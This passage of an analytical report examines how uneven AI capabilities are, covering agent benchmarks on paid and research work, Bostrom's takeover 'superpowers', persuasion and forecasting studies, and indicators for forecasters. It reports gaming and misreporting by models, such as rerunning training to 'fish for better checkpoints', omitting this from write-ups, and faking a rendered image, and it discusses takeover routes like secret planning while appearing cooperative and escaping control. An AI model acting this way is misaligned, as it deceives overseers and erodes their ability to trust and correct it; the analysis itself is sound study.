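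*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested an alternative called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the long material in a file. The model writes a short program that cuts the file into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of the model, and collects the answers. Each call is then short and familiar to the model, even if the whole task is new.

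Zhang and colleagues trained models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With a harness, scores on the long versions stayed close to those on the short ones. Without it, the same model learned the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. The harness also helped training carry over between subjects. A model trained to find documents with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because both tasks follow the same plan.

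Splitting a task into separate model calls works when the pieces are nearly independent. A model can handle a thousand customer complaints in a thousand separate calls, but the price, staffing and location of a new shop depend on one another. The tests also used problems with known answers, which business plans rarely have.

### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers have already done for pay, such as redesigning a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, though half took less than 11.5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The agent receives the client's brief and files. It passes a project if at least two of three evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects it passes is its *automation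 rate*.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports pass rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. The index has so few projects that luck could move the top score by four or five points, but that is too little to explain the rise.

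Some of the rise came from better conditions. The limit on what an agent could spend per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents also got a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent as a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own output, so the critic opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends them back for revision.

The models' pass rates were level or slightly higher on projects that take people longer. A time horizon therefore describes these results badly, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder. For example, the models cannot yet transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

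A low automation rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model failed to combine skills. Scale Labs classified the first agents' failed projects, some in more than one class. Amateurish work appeared in 45.6% of them and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. Only 14.8% had inconsistencies between files, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. These inconsistencies are the clearest sign of trouble joining steps, whereas amateurish work may only mean that the model is bad at drawing. The index doesn't score the steps separately, so nobody can calculate an integration gap from it.

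### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from economically important occupations and compares a model's documents with an expert's. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a recent result on GDPval-AA v2, a variant that uses Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1861, over 100 points above Fable 5. By the Elo formula, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% against the other model. The ratings compare the models but don't show whether an employer could use the work of either.

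AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5, then the leader, met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Opus 5 later led the benchmark by 146 rating points, but that lead doesn't show how many tasks it finished.

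Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports models' average scores and pass rates on 122 professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest average score, 77.4%, which apparently includes partial credit, and it passes 45.9% of the tasks outright.

All these results depend on which jobs the testers chose. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the makers of APEX-Agents, another benchmark, used language models to make its tasks harder, so the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and trading.

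### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, using the standards it applies to employees. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been discarded.

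The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

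In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. Again, no model reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

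Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the 17-point difference on real work comes from something the index doesn't measure. That difference may not reflect a general advantage. If the November round also had 11 tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one task would change the average by nine points. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, though they found it weak at software engineering.

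Epoch's choice of tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that job. If testers keep removing tasks once models can do them, the pass rate will stay at zero however much the models improve.

The two sources of whole-task scores give very different integration gaps:

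| Test | Model | Average score | Whole tasks passed | Integration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% | 45.9% | 31.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6 Astra | 73.1% | 42.6% | 30.5 |
| Epoch's work, October | GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 0% | 65 |
| Epoch's work, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | 0% | 65 |
| Epoch's work, November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | 0% | 82 |

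GPT-6 Astra's gap is twice as large on Epoch's tasks as on Agents' Last Exam. Epoch's tasks rely more on judgement, but they may also have more criteria or stricter graders.

Fable 5.2 has the largest gap in the table because it did the most steps well, so a growing gap can be a sign of progress. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each with probability p. It meets all ten with probability p¹⁰, so the gap is p − p¹⁰. This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 70 points when p is 77%. Forecasters should therefore expect the gap to widen as a model improves and then close quickly, and they need the whole-task score as well to know which stage a model has reached.

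### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the whole process of AI research, from having an idea to showing that it works. The target was SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and instructions to find a new method that beat a strong existing one.

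Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Most of its ideas seem to have come from earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

Both models then made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's left them out. Anyone using such agents for research would have to check every result.

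A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Two newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and recalled its details. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the best score of any model, but still scored below the original method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several bad results.

The human standard is demanding because Epoch chose a successful paper. Most researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented SDPO either. The result shows that the models couldn't match a successful project, but it doesn't compare them with a typical researcher.

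### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on research questions that had no score to improve. They took the central question from each of two strong papers that were not yet public and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open internet. The original papers' authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

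The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as discoveries. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

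The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments. AI could evidently criticise the research and run the experiments, but the agents didn't use the criticism to decide which experiments to run. This is a clearer example of integration failure than most of those in the freelance projects.

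Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the failures recurred, so the choice of model or agent software probably isn't the main cause.

### AI research with people still involved

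Developers report much more success when people remain involved. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant acceleration in its progress. But The News International reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor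 in recent gains. Both statements could be true if a person's small contribution to each change lets AI do the rest much faster.

People at Anthropic make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's 88%, but the two companies count different things. A person who corrects one line counts towards DeepMind's figure, while someone who makes one crucial choice out of a hundred barely changes Anthropic's, so neither figure measures how much each person's input adds.

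The same article describes an apparent success at a whole job. Given a fairly loose instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention it.

### Where combined effort succeeded

The largest success is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of agent time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is stronger evidence that agents can carry out a plan than that they can come up with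 one.

Agents also do well in "speedruns", where the aim is to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable set a record for training an image classifier and added new ideas to an earlier record-holder's method. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, for example by shortening the training schedule. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest in which agents trained a small language model without internet access. The better agents chose their experiments well and interpreted noisy results carefully, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

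Games also give agents a clear goal. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A run takes many decisions that depend on earlier ones, so a model can succeed at a long chain of steps when it can practise against fixed rules.

### What separates the successes from the failures

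| Work | How an attempt is judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | A computer checks the proof | Solved |
| Image-classifier speedrun | Average over 200 runs | New record |
| Inventing a training method | Benchmark scores from costly training runs | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Freelance projects | People compare the finished work | 15.8% passed |
| Epoch's own work | Staff grade by hand | None passed |
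| Open research questions | Experts review the paper | Both rejected |

The successes all had a precise goal and an easy, reliable way to check whether an attempt had reached it. Checking makes repeated attempts worthwhile and limits how far an error spreads. Mathematicians, for example, can divide a proof into smaller statements and check each one before building on it.

The training-method test also had clear, computer-measured scores, but these were not enough, because each attempt required expensive training and luck affected the results. The speedrun's judges ran every solution 200 times, so repeating a run and keeping the best result was almost useless. Fable 5 relied on that tactic when it had to invent a training method. Models from the same family set a record on the speedrun but produced a misleading report on the training-method test.

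The groups also differ in effort. One agent working for six days has 144 hours, about one six-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents may have had. Perhaps 10,000 agents could have answered Kirgis and colleagues' questions too. But more attempts would probably help less with those questions, because nobody could read 10,000 papers, and the single agents left half their budgets unused. An experimenter could test this by running a hundred agents on one question and asking the original authors to review only the paper that an AI judge ranked highest. If that paper did no better than a random one, the judging would be the obstacle.

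Selective publication makes the contrast look sharper than it is. OpenAI had much more reason to publish a solution to a Millennium Prize problem than a large search that failed. Kirgis and colleagues committed to two questions before they knew how well the agents would do. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of large agent efforts succeeds, even in mathematics.

Better AI judges could extend the successes to open-ended work, since developers could then reward whole jobs in training, but current judges are not good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one for freelance projects and adjusted it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was malformed. Catching this required opening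 the 3D model in design software, which AI judges do badly. Training with such a judge would reward more fakes like this. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so developers can already use it to choose between versions, but not to decide whether the work is good enough to sell.

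## Which skills together would give a general strategic advantage?

An AI system that does much ordinary work poorly could still outcompete people and institutions if it had the right few strong skills. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter most to a system trying to take control of the world. The first two columns of this table follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. The third column lists ways each skill might help a system gain another.

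| Superpower | Main use | How it could bring in other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable | Train the missing skill directly |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Choose which skill to gain first |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Persuade experts to help |
| Hacking | Stealing money, computers and infrastructure | Take the tools or funds it needs |
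| Technology research | Building weapons, surveillance or spacecraft | Sell inventions |
| Economic productivity | Earning money | Hire people who have the skill |

Bostrom counts a superhuman skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. A system that beat the best human hacker would not qualify if security companies and intelligence agencies, using their own AI tools, could jointly keep it out.

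Bostrom thinks a system could start without all six superpowers. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself until it does most of that work, and along the way it develops the superpowers it lacked. It then makes a long-term plan in secret while appearing cooperative, and later acts in the open.

He also argues that great strength in only a few areas could let a patient, unified actor take over much of the reachable universe. But that argument assumes the actor has no opponents, and opponents are the main difficulty in any contest for strategic advantage. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a large gain in intelligence may not bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without bringing such a gain, and suggests that an advanced AI might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with more intelligence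 but not correspondingly more power.

### Repairing its own weaknesses

A system that was good enough at AI research could train away its other weaknesses. Morris and colleagues therefore treat peaks in coding and AI research, or in learning how to learn, as possible signs of self-improvement. Engineering slows down much AI research, so a model that codes well could speed it up even if its research ideas were poor. A model that ran experiments more efficiently would have much the same effect as extra computers.

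How far this goes depends on whether repairs get easier or harder. Suppose a system has ten weak skills and the first takes a year to repair. If each repair cuts the time for the next by 20%, all ten take about four and a half years instead of ten. But the system would probably start with the easiest, and if each skill needs 25% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel and the repairs take the full ten years.

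Repairs would also be easiest for skills with quick feedback, such as hacking, so this route may leave long-term strategy until last.

Hardware may be another limit. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that if better models come mainly from more computing power, a system can't improve itself much by rewriting its own code. It would have to acquire more chips, which would require money, allies or stolen computers.

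### Using a few strong skills together

A system that couldn't train a missing skill might buy, borrow or steal it. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 8* suggests that superhuman persuasion could get human researchers to do AI research for the system. Persuasion at an ordinary human level might be enough if the system also had plenty of money, which it could earn or steal.

Forecasting is a single skill that can make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) repeats a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance and the AI knows the true chance is 70%. If the AI bets a quarter of its money each time, the best fraction in this case, its funds grow by a little over 2% per bet on average. Turning $35 into $2 million would take about 500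 such bets, one after another, or two to three a day. The claim is therefore possible, although founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it.

The same success couldn't continue for long, because another seven months at that rate would bring in more than $110 billion, far more than other bettors could lose. Opponents can also change the rules. One member of the reading group imagined a trading AI that came to own a large share of the world's wealth, and another replied that countries would close their stock markets before they let that happen. To keep its advantage, the trading AI would also need enough political skill to prevent those closures.

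Each step from one skill to the next also gives people a chance to notice what the system is doing. If a secret plan has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan stays secret only 12% of the time. A system that operated openly, as a profitable company does, wouldn't need secrecy, but it would have to deal with regulators, courts and competitors.

### Letting people fill the gaps

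An uneven AI system could also give the advantage to the people who control it. They would supply the missing skills, for example by meeting clients, inspecting sites and making the decisions the system makes badly. The system wouldn't need goals of its own or any way to escape control.

Rivals could cancel this advantage by using the same system, so the group would need to keep the system to itself or always have a better one. But equal access might not prevent an advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out that even if both sides in a campaign can use the most persuasive AI, the company that builds it can decide which positions it will argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

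This route requires the least of the AI, so it will probably become possible first. But it leaves some power with everyone whose help the group needs. A general planning a coup needs officers who will obey, and a dishonest company needs accountants who will keep quiet. As the AI's weakest skills improve, the group needs fewer of these people, so fewer people are in a position to refuse.

### Are uneven systems safer?

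In one of two hypotheses about how a system's capability profile relates to risk, Morris and colleagues propose that a system with very uneven capabilities stays dependent on people. It would need someone to cover its gaps to carry out a plan that crosses many fields, so people would be less likely to lose control of it than of a system with more even capabilities.

The second hypothesis is that a rising floor indicates growing risk. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, and a system with a high floor is more likely to have both. Morris and colleagues also expect dangerous peaks to develop more easily in a system whose general ability is already high. They have not tested either hypothesis and call for research on both.

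The two hypotheses can imply opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose a system's best skill rises from 3 to 8 standard deviations above the human average, while its worst rises from 2 below it to exactly average. The system is now more uneven, which makes it safer under the first hypothesis, but its worst skill has improved, which makes it more dangerous under the second. The second conclusion seems more plausible here, because a system depends on people when some of its skills are too weak for the job, and improving its best skill doesn't change that.

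A system's dependence on humans also protects people only if the humans it depends on are willing to refuse. In the third route, they help deliberately. In the second, a system with money could hire contractors who each see only a small part of the plan. Unevenness is also dangerous in itself, because a system may be superhuman in one field but lack the common sense to foresee the harm it does there. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem."

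A rising floor can also come too late to serve as a warning. Morris and colleagues caution that anyone who tracks only the floor could miss a sudden peak in one skill. For example, AI could quickly become much better at finding software flaws, leaving power grids exposed before their owners can fix the flaws.

### Barak and Edelman's objection

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may become far better than people in many fields, but they doubt that this would put it in charge. They argue that people would have AI too, so the contest would be between *long-term AI* and people using *short-term AI*. Short-term AI does work that someone can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Long-term AI pursues strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out over years.

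Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI in every role. Both have excellent engineers, so the all-AI firm has a decisive advantage only if its chief executive is much better than the human one. They argue that for AI to take over, AI with long-term goals would have to be so much more useful than AI with short-term goals that anyone who refused to use it would fall behind.

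They think this is unlikely because the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model beats simple rules of thumb by a wide margin a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks at longer ranges and eventually disappears. If business and politics are similar, extra intelligence helps most with decisions whose results arrive fairly soon. An elaborate ten-year plan would fail for reasons that no planner could have predicted.

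Barak and Edelman also look at whom people choose as leaders. They cite data by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men, whose cognitive scores come from the army's entrance examinations:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
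| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The leaders earn more than the doctors and lawyers but score lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

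Finally, they expect long-term strategy to be hard to train. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action can lead to a dead end, it will rarely reach a success it can learn from. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% get through 1,000.

### How well the argument holds up

The distinction between short-term and long-term work has held up fairly well. Agents have done best on proofs and speedruns, where a computer can check each attempt, and badly on open research questions. But Barak and Edelman draw too neat a boundary between occupations. Many chief executives focus on the next quarter, and scientists need long-term plans too, as a reader of the essay pointed out. Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long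 before Perelman turned it into a proof.

The Swedish data are weaker evidence than they look. Among chief executives, scores rise steadily with firm size, from 0.4 to 0.85, so ability seems to matter more where more is at stake. Doctors may score highest because medical schools select for academic ability, whether or not the daily work requires all of it.

Leaders could also have modest scores for cognitive ability even if it mattered a great deal. Suppose success as a leader depends equally on five unrelated traits, including cognitive ability, and firms choose the best person in every thousand. Those leaders would average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean in cognitive ability, because most would be chosen partly for the other four traits. An AI system that was strong in all five could still be an exceptional leader.

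The argument from chaos applies more to prediction than to strategy. A sailor who can't forecast the wind a week ahead can still win a race by adjusting the sails faster than anyone else. Another of the essay's readers objected more simply that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every kind of long-term plan that works much better than people's, because AI needs only one. They claim only that such plans are unlikely, but even one exception could be serious.

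### Speed, copies and coordination

An AI system might not need better long-term plans to gain a strategic advantage if it could act faster. Suppose an AI-run firm starts out the same size as its rival, makes slightly better decisions, and gains 2% on it every month. After ten years it is about 11 times as large as the rival, without ever planning more than a month ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that the rival would use short-term AI to make the same decisions. But if a manager has to read and approve each one, the rival will be slower, and its owners will have to give up control to keep up.

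Having many copies of a system is another possible advantage. Ten thousand copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do as many human-hours of work as 420,000 people on a 40-hour week. Barak and Edelman's own account of human history supports this point, since they argue that people achieved so much by combining many minds through language, printing and the internet, while individual brains stayed the same. Copies of an AI could pool what they learn much faster than people can.

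Copies of one system might also coordinate better than a human organisation, where departments compete for money and employees have their own ambitions. This depends on the copies having the same goals and being able to trust one another's reports. Identical copies would also share any exploitable weakness like the one in KataGo.

These replies show how AI could win without superhuman foresight, but not that it would. They are strongest where decisions are frequent and results arrive quickly, as in trading or cyberattacks. In a contest that depends on a few slow decisions, such as a merger or a treaty, thinking ten times as fast may help very little.

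### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is a part of strategy that researchers can score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Both teams give probabilities for the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots get a negative score if they do worse than the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

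| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to tell who was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08. Many of those bots were weak, so this doesn't test what thousands of copies of the best one could do, but it does show that having more bots is not enough by itself.

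AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. People took the first two places in the spring. A bot led the summer contest by 20 August (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), and AI systems finished first and second (AFP 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people.

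The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on another test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. However, some of the test's questions come with a market price that forecasters can copy. *The copier line*, an analysis of the results, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that an AI tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does.

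A tie in forecasting may also hide a real difference in skill. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a perfect forecaster says 70% while a weaker one says 60%. The perfect forecaster's average lead is only 2.2 points, because chance decides so much of the outcome. The spring comparison had 99 questions and a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it could easily have missed such a lead. Yet that lead is enough to make a lot of money from repeated bets.

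Most of these questions resolve within a few months, so the results don't test Barak and Edelman's claim about plans that take years. Forecasters also don't have to act on their predictions, and their predictions don't affect the events. A company planning a price cut, however, has to predict how a competitor will react, and the competitor may be trying to mislead it.

### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman are sceptical that AI will be much better than people at manipulation. They compare manipulation to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where being far more intelligent than the dog hardly helps. Hackenburg and colleagues have since compared how well AI and people persuade, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table gives the change in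 agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Increase in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coached round, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

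The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI's skill was roughly human-level, and its speed and longer replies seem to have made its performance superhuman.

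In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

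Persuasion works much less well when the other person hasn't agreed to talk about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

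The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect that could well be zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income to only 60% of the users in the first group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the chatbot affected only those users, it moved them by about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the difference is probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument.

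The two studies are therefore compatible. AI is better than expert persuaders once someone is listening, but getting people to listen is a separate problem. That problem matters less for a system that only has to persuade a few people who already work with it, such as an engineer who can give it more access. Neither study tested this. Participants also had little to lose by changing their minds, and nobody argued the other side, whereas a real campaign has opponents who may be using the same AI.

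### Crises and negotiations

Simulated crises come closer to strategy because each side has to respond to the others. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play all eight countries in an invented world. All five tended to escalate conflicts, often unpredictably, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. These models are now old, and the same model played every country, so the simulation couldn't show whether AI would outmanoeuvre people. It also had no real stakes and no generals or voters who could object to a decision.

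Negotiation contests have a similar gap. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. These results can help people write such instructions, but they don't show how the agents would do against experienced people. Cicero did play Diplomacy against people, and it was better at planning moves than at persuading or deceiving.

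An experiment could get closer to Barak and Edelman's contest by setting teams of people using publicly available AI against an AI system that makes its own decisions. The two sides would negotiate several linked deals over a few months, with real money at stake, and either could bring in new partners, change the subject of the talks or walk away. The AI would have to forecast, persuade and choose its contests at the same time, against opponents who could learn from each round.

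## Which indicators should forecasters track?

Until someone stages such a contest, forecasters have to rely on less direct measurements. There are so many of these that anyone can find one to support the forecast they already favour. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing a short list in advance and asking four questions about each indicator:

- Does it change before AI gains a general strategic advantage, or only afterwards?
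- Does anyone publish it regularly?
- Could a developer improve it without improving the ability behind it?
- What would a false alarm look like?

No indicator does well on all four, partly because precise indicators tend to be narrow. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that red lines for AI that automates AI research become less relevant to the underlying danger as they become more concrete.

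### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Definition | Latest reading | Change that should move a forecast | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor across skills | Lowest score on a fixed list of skills, compared with people | 0 out of 10 for storing memories (GPT-5, 2025) | Every skill on the list reaches the human average | A tool or another model may already cover the weak skill |
| Closing time | Time from a published failure to a human-level mark fixed in advance | About 8 months (ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup) | Gaps that no computer can mark start closing within a year | Developers concentrate on famous tests |
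| Integration gap | Average score on the steps minus the share of whole jobs passed | 82 points (Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's work) | Whole-job passes rise from 0% to 25% | The size of the gap depends on how strict the graders are |
| Marginal human contribution | Team's score minus the AI's score alone | −16 points (physicians with GPT-4) | It falls to zero on whole jobs, even with capable people | A badly divided job makes a useful person look useless |
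| People's share of the budget | Spending on people as a share of a project's total | About two-thirds in American laboratories | It falls by 10 points in a year while output holds up | Chip prices and salaries also affect it |
| Worst-case performance | Results against the best attacker found within a fixed budget | KataGo lost 42–81% of games after nine rounds of repairs (2024) | New attackers stop finding ways to win | Weaknesses that nobody looked for |
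| Head-to-head strategic results | Score against strong human teams | Level with professional forecasters (summer 2026) | Clear wins in at least three kinds of contest | Fixed rules stop rivals from changing the contest |
| AI research without human steering | Share of research tasks that AI completes with nobody directing it | 0% at Anthropic, with AI leading 26% (August 2026) | The share is above zero in two readings running | People may approve work they don't understand |

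The suggested changes are judgement calls, but a forecaster who writes them down before the next reading will find it harder to explain away a surprise. The next table applies the four questions.

| Indicator | Early? | Regular? | Hard to game? | Possible false alarm |
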